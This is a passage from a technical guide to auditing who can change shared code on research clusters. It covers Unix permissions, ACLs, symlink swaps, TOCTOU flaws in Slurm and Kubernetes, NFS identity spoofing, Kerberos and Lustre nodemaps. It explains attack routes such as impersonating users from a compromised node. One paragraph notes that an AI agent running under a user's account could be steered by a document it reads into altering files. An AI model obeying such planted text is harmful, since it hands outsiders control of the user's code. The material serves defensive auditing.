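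The number of accounts matters because an intruder needs only one of them. If each account had a 1 in 200 chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft among *n* accounts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 7% for the 14 members of `vis-core` and 70% for the 240. The 1 in 200 figure is invented, and real thefts are not independent, since an intruder who has one account often uses it to get the next. Even so, the risk is much higher with 240 accounts than with the one account in the listing.

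### How write access spreads

Much of this access comes from defaults. A umask of 002 leaves new files with mode 0664 and new directories with 0775, so the group that owns them can write to them. This is harmless where each user has a private group with no other members. In a setgid project directory, however, new files belong to the project's group, so everyone in the project can edit them.

A stricter umask does not prevent the problem if other people can write to the directory. On Boston University's shared cluster the default umask is 022, but group members can write to the top-level directory of each project. As with `crop.py`, only the owner appears able to change a new file there, but anyone in the group can replace it. Users who want colleagues to edit their files can put a umask of 007 in `.bashrc`, though the university reminds them that this affects every file they later create,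 in any directory. UC Riverside's *File Permission Advice* recommends setting the same umask only for the current session and advises against putting it in `.bashrc`. Riverside's advice seems better for shared code, because a umask set in `.bashrc` also applies in the directories of every other group the user joins.

Administrators who tighten default permissions often do so to keep files private. In February 2026, UC Riverside changed its default so that people outside a user's group can no longer read new files. Group members could not write to new files before the change and still cannot, so the number of effective writers is the same.

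Other access comes from quick fixes. A job stops with "permission denied", and someone runs `chmod -R 777` on the project tree, which lets every user who can reach it write to everything in it. *Data Security Best Practices* (2023), from the US national laboratory NREL, strongly recommends against mode 777 on home and scratch directories and offers a shared project space instead. Professional administrators also make access too broad when fixing these errors. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) found that 38.1% of the cases they studied introduced a security misconfiguration, often because the administrator granted more access than the person needed.

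Recursive commands can also change permissions on files the user didn't mean to include. UC Riverside mentions users who run one on their home directory and accidentally loosen the permissions on their SSH settings. SSH may then stop working properly, which reveals the mistake, but a Python package with the same permissions keeps working, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

Files can keep their old permissions when they are moved or copied. A file moved into a project directory keeps its owner and group, and NeSI warns that a moved directory will probably lack the setgid bit, so files later created in it will not get the project's group either. Archive-style copies such as `cp -a` also preserve modes, so a directory with mode 777 on a workstation will keep that mode on the cluster. NeSI adds that a copy which preserves an owner or group that does not exist on the cluster may have odd permissions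 that the user can't fix.

Groups can change without any change to the files. An administrator may create a group for reading a dataset, and the team may later use it as a mailing list and then as the group that owns its code. Members may not keep track of these changes. Smetters and Good (2009) mined more than ten years of a company's document-sharing data and found that users belonged to more access groups than people had reported in earlier studies.

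People also change projects or leave. *Baaz* (Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg, 2010), which describes a system for finding access mistakes, observes that organizations rarely revoke permissions granted for a short collaboration. On a cluster, a former member who is still in the group keeps write access to the tree. Even after being removed from the group, that person can still change the files he or she created if the directories above are open to everyone, because a file's owner can make it writable again. And if the site gives a departed user's ID to a new account, the new user becomes the owner of those files.

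Counting accounts understates how many people can change the code when an account is shared. Louisiana State University's *How to share directories for collaborative work* says that many collaborators there decide to use a single login for the whole group, although the university forbids this and may suspend everyone involved. An audit lists such an account once, however many people know its password, and a log cannot show which of them made a change.

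Automated services raise a similar difficulty, since a nightly synchronization or a build service often runs with a user's rights. On NeSI's cluster, a file created by an automatic process belongs to the user the process ran as, so a file listing does not distinguish Bo's edits from those made by Bo's scripts. AI agents can do more than a fixed script. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper on the authority of agents built on language models, catalogs 24 outcomes that involve file permissions and metadata, including assigning a file to another group and making a script executable. An agent that runs under Bo's account does not increase the number of accounts that can change the code, but anyone who can influence the agent, for instance through a document it reads, may gain some control over every tree that Bo can write to.

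### Measurements on research systems

Few researchers have measured file permissions on shared research systems, and the available figures are old.

In *A Distributed File System for a Wide-Area High Performance Computing Infrastructure*, Walker (2010) examined the scratch directories of 1,964 users at the Texas Advanced Computing Center to see how often scientists share files. He chose this cluster because its default umask of 077 gives only the owner access, so any group access would show a deliberate choice. Only one user had given the group read and write permission.

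Walker examined personal scratch directories, not project trees, so his result does not show that group-writable code is rare. He also warns that it cannot be generalized to sites with looser defaults. If anything, it suggests that users seldom change the default they are given. On a cluster like NeSI's, where every project directory starts out writable by the whole project, the same habit would leave nearly all of them that way.

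The other measurement is from the 1990s. Cardo's *Securing the User's Work Environment* describes scans of the Cray and SGI supercomputers at NASA's Ames Research Center. A program compared each file's group with its owner's groups and found problems with over 350,000 files. Cardo gives the example of a user who moves to a competing company's project on the same machine, but whose files still belong to the old project's group. The problems arose partly because the center updated group ownership only on the first day of each new allocation period, so accounts it activated later kept their old groups.

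That figure is large, but it cannot be converted to a rate because Cardo does not give the total number of files. A file with the wrong group is also not necessarily writable by that group. The scan does show that a single faulty procedure can set the wrong permissions on many files, and that a user looking at one directory would not notice the scale of the problem.

Das and colleagues do give a total, for an organization's file server that held confidential data. Their program looked for users whose access differed slightly from that of their peers, and administrators then judged each finding. The administrators confirmed ten security issues, which gave 7 users unwarranted access to 1,639 of 105,682 directories, or about 1.6%. The program missed some mistakes, so the true share was higher. But this was an office server, and the concern was mainly who could see the data. On a research cluster,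 most of the exposure may come from access that everyone considers correct, like that of the 160 members of vision, and a search for anomalies would not report it.

Warnings to users are weaker evidence. NREL advises against mode 777, which it probably wouldn't do if nobody used it. NASA's *User Directory Permissions* gives users of another NASA system a command for finding their own world-writable directories. Neither organization publishes a count, and nobody has measured how often people other than the author can change shared code on today's GPU clusters.

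Large sites could use an index of file metadata to work out who can change their code. *GUFI* (Manno, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory that records the owner, group and mode of every file on several filesystems. Administrators can query it as a database, so a short query could count group-writable Python files by group size.

### What an audit misses

At sites without such an index, `find` does the work. NASA's command searches for files that everyone can write, which would pass over the whole of the vision example. This version includes group permissions and condenses the result:

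```
find /projects/vision -xdev ! -type l -perm /022 \
  -printf '%m %u %g\n' | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn
```

It prints each combination of mode, owner and group with a count of the matching files and directories, so a tree with a million files may produce only a few dozen lines. The option `! -type l` leaves out symbolic links, whose own permission bits have no effect. The output also omits anyone who owns a read-only file in the tree, and the directories above `/projects/vision`, which `namei` covers.

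In Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, groups can contain other groups, so a group on a project tree that looks small may include a whole department through two or three levels of nesting. Varonis' *The Journey to File Permission Perfection* says that listing the users with access to a single directory by hand can take hours or days, though Varonis sells software for this task and has a reason to stress the difficulty. The `id` command normally includes a user's nested groups, but the number of levels it follows depends on how the machine is set up, so an auditor should compare its output for a few accounts with the directory itself.

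ACLs are easy to misread in a listing. Where a file has one, the middle three permission characters no longer describe the file's group. They show the mask, which is the most that the group or any individually named user or group can have. Here `ls` suggests that the vision group can write to `config.py`:

```
$ ls -l config.py
-rw-rw----+ 1 bo vision 640 Nov 30 10:02 config.py
$ getfacl -c config.py
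user::rw-
user:dana:rw-
group::r--
mask::rw-
other::---
```

In fact the group can only read it, and the other writer is Dana, whose name `ls` does not print. `getfacl -R -s` searches a tree and prints only the files that have an ACL of this kind. NFS version 4 has its own type of ACL, so `getfacl` may show nothing unusual there, and the auditor needs `nfs4_getfacl`. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI) gives a similar warning in a secure-coding rule, whose directory check is reliable only on filesystems that fully follow Unix permissions.

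Permissions can also change as soon as the scan has passed. Under the same rule, programmers should check directories from the root downward, because otherwise someone with rights on an upper directory could rename and re-create a lower one after the check. In a large filesystem, the delay is much longer. At Los Alamos, a scan of 225 million files on one Lustre filesystem took 216 minutes, and the index takes in new scans every four hours. If a scan starts every four hours, an entry can be more than seven hours old before it is replaced. Some sites reset permissions automatically, but that also leaves gaps. UNSW's *Secure file permissions*, for computing users at an Australian university, says that the system removes world-writable permission overnight, so anyone may be able to write to a file for most of a day. Livermore Computing (2020) monitors a list of directories and resets permissions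 for outsiders but not for groups, so the resets would not affect any of the 160.

According to Chari and colleagues, on a Unix filesystem where only root can change a file's owner, nobody outside the set of manipulators can join it later unless someone already in it grants the access. But an administrator can add someone to a group without touching the filesystem, so each audit should save a copy of the group lists and compare it with the previous one.

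If someone sets a directory to 777 for ten minutes, a file that another user replaces in that time stays replaced after the mode is restored. Cardo points out that this leaves a trace in the change time, which Unix stores for each file separately from the modification time and updates whenever the contents or permissions change. Users can set the modification time to any value, but they cannot set the change time with ordinary commands. Adding `-newerct '2026-12-01 02:00'` to a `find` command lists everything that has changed since a scan at that hour, including directories whose permissions look the same as before.

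## Symbolic links and swapped directories

The `find` command for auditing a project tree leaves out symbolic links. They need a separate audit because replacing one can switch a job to different code without changing any existing source file.

### How Linux follows a path

When a program opens `/projects/vision/latest/loss.py`, the kernel starts at the root directory and looks up one component at a time, as Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* explains. It finds `projects` in `/`, then `vision` in `projects`, then `latest` in `vision`. Because `latest` is a symbolic link containing `trainlib`, the kernel looks for `trainlib` in `vision`, then for `loss.py` inside it. The next time a program opens the path, the kernel resolves it again. One path can pass through as many as 40 links, and each may be in a directory that different users can write to.

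A symbolic link stores a path, not a reference to a particular file, according to Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)*. It can therefore point to another filesystem or to a path that doesn't exist yet. If the path begins with a slash, the lookup starts from the root directory of the process that follows the link. In a container, that is usually the container's root, so the same link may lead to one directory on the login node and another inside a containerized job.

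On Linux, `ls` shows `lrwxrwxrwx` for `latest`, as it does for every ordinary symbolic link. Linux never uses these permission bits and `chmod` can't change them, so they don't mean that anyone can change the link.

Linux has no operation for editing the text inside a link. To change where `latest` leads, someone has to put a new link in its place, which takes write permission on `/projects/vision`. All 160 members of the vision group have that permission. Bo owns `latest`, but ownership gives much less control over a link than over a file. The owner of a read-only file can make it writable again, whereas a link's owner who cannot write to the directory cannot redirect the link. (In a sticky directory ownership does matter, because other members of the group cannot remove or rename Bo's link.)

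### A link that moves to another version

Teams often keep each release of their code in its own directory and point a link named `current` or `latest` at the one that jobs should use. Suppose that the vision group does this in a group-writable directory called `releases`, where each version holds a complete copy of `trainlib`:

```
$ ls -l /projects/vision/releases
drwxr-sr-x 3 bo vision 4096 Oct 20 11:02 2.3
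drwxr-sr-x 3 bo vision 4096 Nov 24 15:48 2.4
lrwxrwxrwx 1 bo vision    3 Nov 24 15:50 current -> 2.4
```

After adding version 2.5, Bo can switch everyone to it with two commands:

```
ln -s 2.5 current.new
mv -T current.new current
```

The second command replaces the old link in a single step. According to Linux man-pages' *rename(2)*, no other process will find `current` missing during the replacement, but on NFS a rename may report failure even though the server has carried it out. A publishing script should therefore run `readlink current` afterwards instead of relying on the error.

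Anyone else who can write to `releases` can run the same commands with a different target. Amara could point `current` at a directory of her own, or back at 2.3, which may have a bug that 2.4 fixed. Neither change alters a file in any release, so if the team had kept checksums of every file in 2.4, the checksums would still match even though Bo's queued job would run different code.

The switch leaves a trace in the new link's change time, so `find` with `-type l` and `-newerct` lists links created or replaced since a given date.

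### A link that leaves a protected tree

A home directory that only its owner can access may still contain a link to a directory that others can access. For example, bwHPC recommends such a link for Enroot's unpacked images on NEMO2. Images of several gigabytes each can soon fill a home quota, so users replace `~/.local/share/enroot` with a link to a workspace, a directory on separate storage with an expiry date.

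From then on, the workspace's permissions determine who can change the user's containers. bwHPC's example command does not request a shared workspace. However, bwHPC Wiki's *NEMO2/Workspaces/Advanced Features* also describes a `-G` option, which makes a workspace writable by a whole group. If Bo had used it for the vision group, the path to an unpacked PyTorch container might look like this:

```
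$ namei -l /home/bo/.local/share/enroot/pyxis_pytorch
f: /home/bo/.local/share/enroot/pyxis_pytorch
drwxr-xr-x root root    /
drwxr-xr-x root root    home
drwx------ bo   bo      bo               <- closed to everyone else
drwx------ bo   bo      .local
drwx------ bo   bo      share
lrwxrwxrwx bo   bo      enroot -> /work/classic/bo-enroot
drwxr-xr-x root root      /
drwxr-xr-x root root      work
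drwxr-xr-x root root      classic
drwxrws--- bo   vision    bo-enroot      <- 160 people can write here
drwxr-sr-x bo   vision  pyxis_pytorch
```

The other members of vision cannot see into Bo's home directory, but they can reach the workspace directly at `/work/classic/bo-enroot` and replace the container there, just as Amara could replace `augment`. Bo's next job that names the container would start from their copy.

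That consequence follows from the permissions alone, and bwHPC does not report that anyone has exploited it. bwHPC Wiki's *Workspaces/Advanced Features/Sharing* does warn that improper sharing lets malicious users inject code into a workspace. It lists `-G` as one of the proper methods, but that option suits a group's data and is a poor choice for one person's containers. Users who follow the quota advice should give the container store its own workspace, without `-G`.

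Administrators can easily overlook a link like Bo's. By default, `find` and recursive `chmod` and `chown` do not enter directories through links they encounter along the way, according to the Linux man-pages. If Bo ran `chmod -R go-w ~`, the command would remove write access for group and others in the home directory but leave the workspace's permissions unchanged.

A link can also outlast its target, for example when the site removes an expired workspace. Anyone who can then create a directory at the old path controls which files the link leads to. On NEMO2 the workspace path includes the user's name, so another user is unlikely to get the same path. An old link into a scratch directory where anyone can create files is more dangerous.

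### Privileged programs that check a path and then use it

Programs that run as root often handle paths that ordinary users control. Such a program may check a path and then pass it to another operation, which resolves it again. If a user puts a symbolic link in the path between the check and the second resolution, the operation acts on something the program never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

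Kubernetes had a flaw of this kind in the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each node. A pod can mount a single subdirectory of a volume through the `subPath` setting, and the kubelet has to ensure that the subdirectory is inside the volume. Cullen (2021) announced in *CVE-2021-25741* that a user might be able to reach files outside the volume, including files on the node's own filesystem. The flaw was most serious on clusters where administrators had restricted mounts of host directories, because it bypassed that restriction.

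The kubelet already had a defense, added after an earlier link flaw. It opened the subdirectory, checked it, and gave the mount program a reference to the open directory instead of a path. But by default the mount program converted the reference back into a path and looked it up again (Google, 2021). The fix calls the mount program with an option that turns off this conversion. Cullen lists versions 1.19.15, 1.20.11, 1.21.5 and 1.22.2 as the first fixed releases, and says that sites unable to upgrade could disable the `subPath` feature.

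The races in Slurm had a wider range of effects. *Slurm Versions 23.02.6 and 22.05.10 Are Now Available (CVE-2023-41914)* (2023), from Slurm's developer SchedMD, describes several in `slurmd` and `slurmstepd`, the programs that run jobs on compute nodes. One could let a user take ownership of any file on the system. Others could let a user overwrite any file on a compute node, but without controlling the data written, or delete everything in a directory on the node. François Diakhate of CEA, a French research organization, reported the original problem, and SchedMD found the related ones when it audited the rest of Slurm's file handling. The announcement does not name the operations that raced or mention symbolic links. SchedMD considered the fixes too complex to add to older releases and urged sites to upgrade immediately.

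Flaws like these can make a count of effective writers wrong. If any user can take ownership of `loss.py`, its permissions and group no longer show who can change it. (Whether root on a compute node can do this to a file on shared storage depends on the storage server.) An audit should therefore record the versions of Slurm, Kubernetes and the container programs along with the permissions. This record needs regular updates because new flaws are still being found. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) describes three more involving replaced paths in runc, a widely used program for starting containers, fixed in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3.

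Developers can avoid most such races by opening a file or directory once, then checking and using that open object, which is unaffected if the path is renamed or replaced. Linux 5.6 added a system call, `openat2`, for trusted programs that handle untrusted paths. It can refuse every link in a path or reject a path that leaves a given directory. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* cautions against refusing links everywhere, because users rely on them and working systems could break. `openat2` would not help with Bo's imports, since Python opens modules without it and the team put `current` there on purpose.

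### What `protected_symlinks` covers

Linux has a setting called `fs.protected_symlinks`, which might seem to solve the problem. When an administrator sets it to 1, the kernel follows a symbolic link only if at least one of three conditions holds, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_sys_fs(5)*:

- The user following the link owns it.
- The link is not in a directory that is both sticky and world-writable.
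- The link and the directory that holds it have the same owner.

The restriction is off by default (0) in the kernel. Ubuntu's *File handling* describes it as part of modern Ubuntu releases, and Ziemiańska notes in *symlink.7* that Debian turns it on too. Cook, who submitted the restriction to the kernel's developers, was concerned with directories like `/tmp`, where a program running as root might follow another user's link.

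A project tree normally meets the second condition, so the kernel follows every link in it:

| Directory | Mode | Sticky | World-writable | Restriction applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/tmp` | 1777 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `/projects/vision` | 2770 | No | No | No |
| `/projects/vision` with a sticky bit | 3770 | Yes | No | No |
| `/projects/vision` opened to everyone | 2777 | No | Yes | No |

A group-writable workspace at a bwHPC site is also outside the scope because, according to the bwHPC Wiki, the `-G` option sets ordinary group permissions and a bit that makes them inheritable.

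Setting the related options `protected_regular` and `protected_fifos` to 2 extends them to group-writable sticky directories. `protected_symlinks` has no such value. If it did, Bo could follow only links created by Bo or root in `/projects/vision`, because root owns the directory. A `latest` link made by Bo would stop working for all of Bo's colleagues.

### Auditing the links

The following steps extend the effective-writers procedure to links.

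1. Find the links. This command prints every link in a tree with the text it contains:

   ```
   find /projects/vision -type l -printf '%p -> %l\n'
   ```

Links above the tree or in a home directory will not appear, so it also helps to run `namei -l` on each path in the inventory of shared code.

2. Resolve each link inside a test job, with the same container and mounts as the real one. `readlink -e` prints the final path and fails if any part of it is missing. The result on the login node may differ. Apptainer, for example, leaves out its default mount of the working directory if links in that directory's path lead to different places on the host and in the container.

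3. Work out the effective writers of each link and of each target, and combine the lists. For the link itself, count the people who can change the directories leading to it.

4. Record the resolved path when the user submits the job, and make the job use that path instead of the link:

   ```
   code=$(readlink -e /projects/vision/releases/current) || exit 1
   sbatch --comment="$code" --export=ALL,CODE_DIR="$code" train.sh
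   ```

Here `train.sh` has to load its code from `$CODE_DIR`. If someone points `current` at another version while the job waits in the queue overnight, the job still uses the version that was current at submission. The comment records the path with the job's other details.

5. Prefer versioned directories, and put each change in a new one. A job that names `releases/2.4` directly does not depend on `current` at all. The drawbacks are that users have to edit their job scripts to get a bug fix, and that old versions take up space until nobody needs them.

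### Why a recorded path does not fix the contents

Suppose Bo's job has recorded the path `/projects/vision/releases/2.4`. This protects the job from a change to `current`, but the path is only a name, which the kernel will resolve again when the job starts. Recording a path at submission and using it later is therefore also a check followed by a use.

The contents can change in two ways while the recorded path stays the same. Amara can write to `releases`, so she can rename `2.4` and put another directory or a link in its place. Or Bo can correct a line of `loss.py` in place and forget that a job is waiting.

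Recording the directory's inode number, which identifies it within its filesystem, would usually reveal Amara's replacement. It would not reveal Bo's edit, because changing a file's contents doesn't change the inode number of the file or its directory. To ensure that a job runs the code that was in `2.4` at submission, the cluster has to prevent all writes to that directory or check the files themselves.

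## Whether the storage server knows who is writing

Permissions only protect a file if the storage server can identify the user behind each request. When Amara saves a file on the login node, the login node has already checked her password or key. On most NFS systems, the server doesn't verify her identity itself and relies on what the login node reports. A count of 160 effective writers therefore holds only if every machine mounting the storage reports the correct user for each request.

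### The numbers in an NFS request

Under AUTH_SYS, the default NFS identity scheme, each request carries an arbitrary ID, the name of the calling machine, a user number, a group number and up to 16 more group numbers (the standard's definition, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *System Authentication*). None of these is a password or signature. According to *exports(5)*, Linux's NFS server uses the user and group numbers in the request to decide access.

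Suppose Amara's user number is 1001 and Bo's is 1002. The login node puts 1001 into Amara's requests. A machine that put in 1002 instead would get Bo's access, and any file it created would belong to Bo.

The server's settings limit who can send false numbers. Each exported directory has a list of machines that may mount it. The `secure` option, which is on by default, also rejects AUTH_SYS requests unless they come from a network port below 1024, and on Unix systems only root can normally use those ports. An ordinary user on the login node therefore can't simply run a program that sends false numbers, but root can, and so can the owner of a laptop that obtains an address on the list. If the administrator has set `insecure`, ordinary users can too.

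Root squash, which Linux servers apply by default, does not stop root on a client from acting as another user. The server treats requests from user number 0 as coming from an unprivileged account, usually number 65534, but *exports(5)* notes that this does not affect any other number. Red Hat's *File Permissions* advises administrators never to turn root squash off, but also explains that root on a client can use `su` to become a user who has access to particular files. The server then receives that user's number and does not squash it. Oracle's *NFS Authentication and Encryption Options* (2017) describes AUTH_SYS as easily defeated by anyone with root on a client.

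Root squash does protect files that only root can write. If root owned `crop.py` and every directory above it, and none of them were group-writable, an intruder with root on a compute node could not gain write access by impersonating an ordinary account. Making a publishing account called `publisher` the owner would not give the same protection, because the intruder could claim its user ID as easily as Bo's.

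On an AUTH_SYS server, anyone with root on any client can in effect write to almost any shared file. If only the four administrators have root, this gives nobody new write access, but many people gain it at a site that lets researchers mount project storage on workstations they manage themselves. An intruder who has taken over one compute node can already change what runs on that node, and AUTH_SYS also lets that intruder change what runs on all the others.

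### More than 16 groups

The limit of 16 extra groups matters on clusters that create a group for every project. If Bo belongs to 20 extra groups, the client leaves out four. VAST Data's *NFS 16 Group Limit* says that the client alone chooses which ones, and that users generally can't control the choice. If the vision group is one of the four, the server would refuse Bo's writes to `/projects/vision`, even though `id` on the login node lists Bo as a member.

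Users see this as an unexplained "permission denied", which Red Hat's *What is the maximum number of groups (GIDs) a user can belong* lists as a symptom. Someone unaware of the limit may well run `chmod -R 777`, which works because access no longer depends on Bo's groups.

Many servers can look up a user's groups themselves. Red Hat's *What is the maximum number of groups a user can belong to* describes the Linux option, `--manage-gids`, which makes the server take the user number from the request and look up that user's groups in its own records. NetApp and VAST Data have similar settings. With the lookup on, a client can no longer add the vision group to the list of extra groups for someone who isn't a member.

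The lookup still starts from a user number that the client states. An intruder who states 1002 gets all of Bo's groups, including any that the old limit would have cut off. NetApp's *How does AUTH SYS Extended Groups change NFS authentication* also says that the server keeps the primary group number from the request, for compatibility with setgid. A client could therefore presumably still claim membership in the vision group by sending that group's number as its primary group.

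An audit has to take group memberships from the same source as the server. When the server looks up groups itself, it ignores those defined only on a client, so a list made with `id` on the login node may include people whom the server would refuse.

### Kerberos and long jobs

With Kerberos, the NFS server can verify who the user is instead of relying on the client machine to identify them. A central service holds a key for each user and each server. After Bo logs in, the service issues a ticket, which Bo's machine uses to get a second ticket for the NFS server. The server can verify the second ticket with its own key, and the ticket identifies the user as Bo. Root on a machine that has none of Bo's tickets can't write as Bo.

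NFS supports three Kerberos modes. `krb5` authenticates the user but does not protect file contents in transit, so someone who controlled a switch could alter `loss.py` on its way to a job. `krb5i` adds an integrity check that detects such changes. `krb5p` also encrypts the traffic. For shared code, `krb5i` is usually enough, because keeping `loss.py` secret does not help a job run the right version.

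The server must also refuse the old scheme. An export with `sec=krb5i:sys` accepts both, and an intruder would choose `sys`.

Kerberos greatly reduces the damage an intruder can do from a compromised machine, but it does not protect users whose tickets are on that machine, because root there can usually read them. If only Bo has a job on a compromised compute node, the intruder can act as Bo until the ticket expires. Under AUTH_SYS, the same intruder could act as any of the 160 members of vision.

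The main difficulty on a cluster is that Kerberos tickets expire. They typically last hours (Macklem and Lever, 2025, *Remote Procedure Call Identity Squashing via x.509 Certificate Fields*), while a training job may wait in the queue overnight and then run for a week. Once the ticket expires, the job can't open its own code or save a checkpoint, and Bo has gone home and can't type a password to get a new one.

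Burian (2025) asked the Slurm users' mailing list, in *Slurm and Kerberos/GSSAPI*, how to give batch jobs proper credentials. An administrator named William replied that his site uses AUKS, a program that renews Kerberos tickets and passes them to the compute nodes. All of the site's shared storage uses NFS version 4 with Kerberos, so users need a ticket even to reach their login directories. Most mounts use `krb5i`, and very few use `krb5p`, which is slower.

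William's users had to give up some convenience. The login node needs their password to obtain a ticket that works for storage, so they can't log in with SSH keys and have to turn off one form of automatic login in their SSH programs. Editors that connect to the cluster in the background, such as VS Code, don't work smoothly. William wrote that the setup has "quite a few moving parts" but works, and that it helped to have full access to the site's account system. He also conceded that the restrictions would be a greater burden for developers who edit and run Python remotely, which describes most GPU clusters. (A renewal service also handles many users' credentials, so it needs as much protection as the storage server.)

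### Encryption without a user's identity

Myklebust and Lever, in *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, give two reasons why AUTH_SYS remains common. Kerberos takes a lot of work to run on a large scale, since administrators have to supply keys to every client, including short-lived ones. It also usually requires the same organization to manage the identities of machines and users, which doesn't suit cloud providers whose customers manage their own users. Their 2022 standard adds TLS, the encryption used by secure websites, to NFS traffic.

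In the simpler form of TLS, the client verifies the server but remains anonymous to it. With mutual authentication, the client also presents a certificate, so a laptop can't get in just by taking a compute node's address. In both cases, the user numbers sent over the encrypted connection are still unverified. As Myklebust and Lever explain, the server can't tell whether a certificate represents one user or many users of the same machine, so it can't use the certificate to authenticate users.

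A Linux server with TLS enabled still accepts unencrypted clients unless the administrator restricts the export, according to *exports(5)*. The `xprtsec=mtls` option requires clients to present a certificate.

In a July 2025 draft, Macklem and Lever proposed a way to connect the two. A certificate would name one user, and the server would treat every request on a connection made with that certificate as coming from that user. They intended this for laptops and for long-running services in their own container or virtual machine. It would also suit a job whose processes all run as Bo, if the site could issue a certificate for each job. They listed a complete implementation for FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, but none for Linux.

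Authentication lets the server verify who is writing to a file, but it leaves no proof of the writer's identity in the file. Suppose the vision group moves to `krb5p`, and Amara changes a line of `loss.py`. The server verifies that the writer is Amara and accepts the edit because she has permission. The file's owner does not change, since Unix records who owns a file, not who last edited it. The next morning, Bo's job reads Amara's line over an encrypted connection from a verified server. Nothing in the file identifies her as the editor, though a server log may.

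### Lustre's network identifiers and nodemaps

By default, Lustre trusts its clients even more than NFS does. Its servers accept the user and group numbers that clients send, and anyone who becomes root on a client can reach all the data, according to Degremont's (2023) talk about NVIDIA's SuperPOD, *Cross-Realm Lustre Kerberos on Large GPU clusters*. Unlike Linux's NFS server, Lustre does not squash root unless an administrator sets that up. AWS's *Lustre root squash* says the feature is also off on new filesystems in Amazon's managed service. Without authentication, any machine that can reach the storage network and knows the names of the management server and the filesystem can mount the filesystem, according to Buisson's (2023) *Lustre Kerberos Update*. Such a machine could even join as a storage server.

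Lustre administrators use nodemaps to set rules for clients. Each client has a network identifier (NID), which is its address and the name of its network, such as `192.168.1.17@tcp`. A nodemap is a group of NIDs with common rules. When a client connects, Lustre finds the nodemap that contains its NID and applies that nodemap's rules to the client's requests.

Two properties matter most. With `admin` set to 1, root on the client remains root on the filesystem. With `trusted` set to 1, Lustre accepts the client's other user and group numbers as they are. If `trusted` is 0, Lustre translates each number with a table that the administrator supplies. Numbers missing from the table are squashed to an unprivileged ID, or refused if `deny_unknown` is set. Without the newer ID offsets, the combinations work like this:

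| `admin` | `trusted` | Root on the client | Bo's number, 1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Remains root | Accepted as stated |
| 0 | 1 | Squashed | Accepted as stated |
| 1 | 0 | Remains root | Translated, squashed or refused |
| 0 | 0 | Squashed | Translated, squashed or refused |

The second row is the usual choice for compute nodes, and it has the same weakness as root squash on NFS. Root on the client can't write as root but can become Bo and write as Bo. The `trusted` setting describes how Lustre treats the machine, not a check the machine has passed.

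A translation table limits the client to the IDs in the table. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) describes ID offsets, which make this easier in Lustre 2.17. In an example from The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026), one tenant's users occupy the IDs from 100,000 to 199,999 on the filesystem and the next tenant's start at 200,000. A client of the first tenant can't become a user of the second, whatever ID it sends. Root on a client can still impersonate any user in the same tenant, so offsets don't separate Amara from Bo if the whole of vision is one tenant.

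Lustre 2.17 also has dynamic nodemaps, which exist only in the servers' memory and suit short-lived uses such as a single job. Each one inherits the rules of a permanent nodemap and can normally only make them stricter. In principle, a scheduler might use one to limit a job's nodes to the submitting user's IDs. Vef and Buisson do not describe that use, and it would not work on nodes that run several users' jobs at once.

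A nodemap can also restrict clients to a subdirectory, which Lustre calls a fileset. This prevents clients from changing files outside that subdirectory, though it doesn't identify who is writing. Auditors have to account for such mounts, because clients that mount `/projects/vision/data` directly bypass the restrictive permissions on `/projects/vision`.

### Jobs that failed after the switch

Turning nodemap on affects every client at once, and it has halted clusters that were working. Buisson (2024) warned in *Lustre Nodemap Update* that Lustre's own servers must belong to a nodemap with `admin` and `trusted` both set to 1. Clients that match no other nodemap go into the default one, which administrators can't delete or give a translation table.

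In January 2025, Roth (2025) told the Lustre mailing list that his site had switched nodemap on with `admin=0` and `trusted=1` for all batch nodes. Slurm jobs then failed with "permission denied" whenever the user's directory was closed to outsiders, though users could still read and write their files from a shell. Buisson (2025) asked whether the servers had their own nodemap, and they did. Roth attributed the failures to Slurm's `slurmstepd`, which starts as root. He said Lustre squashed it to user 99, which could not enter the user's private output directory.

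Both obvious remedies would weaken the protection of shared code. Setting `admin=1` on the batch nodes would give root on any one of them root access to the whole filesystem. Opening the directories to everyone would expose any world-writable files inside. A narrower remedy might be an ACL that lets only the squashed user pass through the directories, if that is all Slurm needs. Roth did not report trying one.

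Kurt Strosahl of Jefferson Lab, a US physics laboratory, had a different failure in February 2026. He had put the servers and the administrative machines in their own nodemaps and left all other clients in the default one, with the same two settings as Roth's. When he activated nodemap, a client outside the administrative group got "permission denied" when it tried to mount the filesystem, but a test client that had mounted it earlier could still write. Hans Henrik (2026) suggested checking the squash IDs, because he thought Lustre's default was 99 and Red Hat's Linux uses another number for its unprivileged user. Rick (2026) suggested trying the older root squash settings. Neither reply established the cause.

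Both sites used the default nodemap for their ordinary compute nodes; Roth did so to avoid listing hundreds of scattered address ranges. But with `trusted=1`, the server also accepts user numbers from any unknown machine on the network. The Lustre Collective instead recommends setting both properties to 0 on the default nodemap, refusing mounts from it, and listing the permitted clients elsewhere.

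The two reports also suggest testing with a new mount from an ordinary compute node and a Slurm job that writes to a private directory, since testing an existing mount proves little. Nodemap changes take tens of seconds to reach all the servers, so a test run right after a change can still show the old rules.

### Keys, tickets and their cost on Lustre

Nodemap rules are only as reliable as the NIDs, and anyone with root on a machine can change its address. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) recommends either keeping users from having root on clients or adding strong authentication, for which Lustre offers shared-secret keys and Kerberos.

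An administrator creates a shared key for a nodemap and installs it on the servers and on that nodemap's clients. When a client connects, the server finds the nodemap for the client's NID and checks whether the client has the matching key. A machine using another tenant's address doesn't have that key, so the server refuses the connection. Like mutual TLS, this scheme authenticates only machines, because users don't have keys.

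By September 2025, developers were working on a property called `gss_identification`, which identifies clients by their key instead of their address. Administrators would then not have to update address ranges when nodes move between tenants, but a stolen key would work from any machine on the network. A related plan would let a client read the key from a file called `.lgss` at the mount point, which makes that file's permissions important. In 2026, The Lustre Collective still listed the lack of strong tenant authentication among Lustre's challenges.

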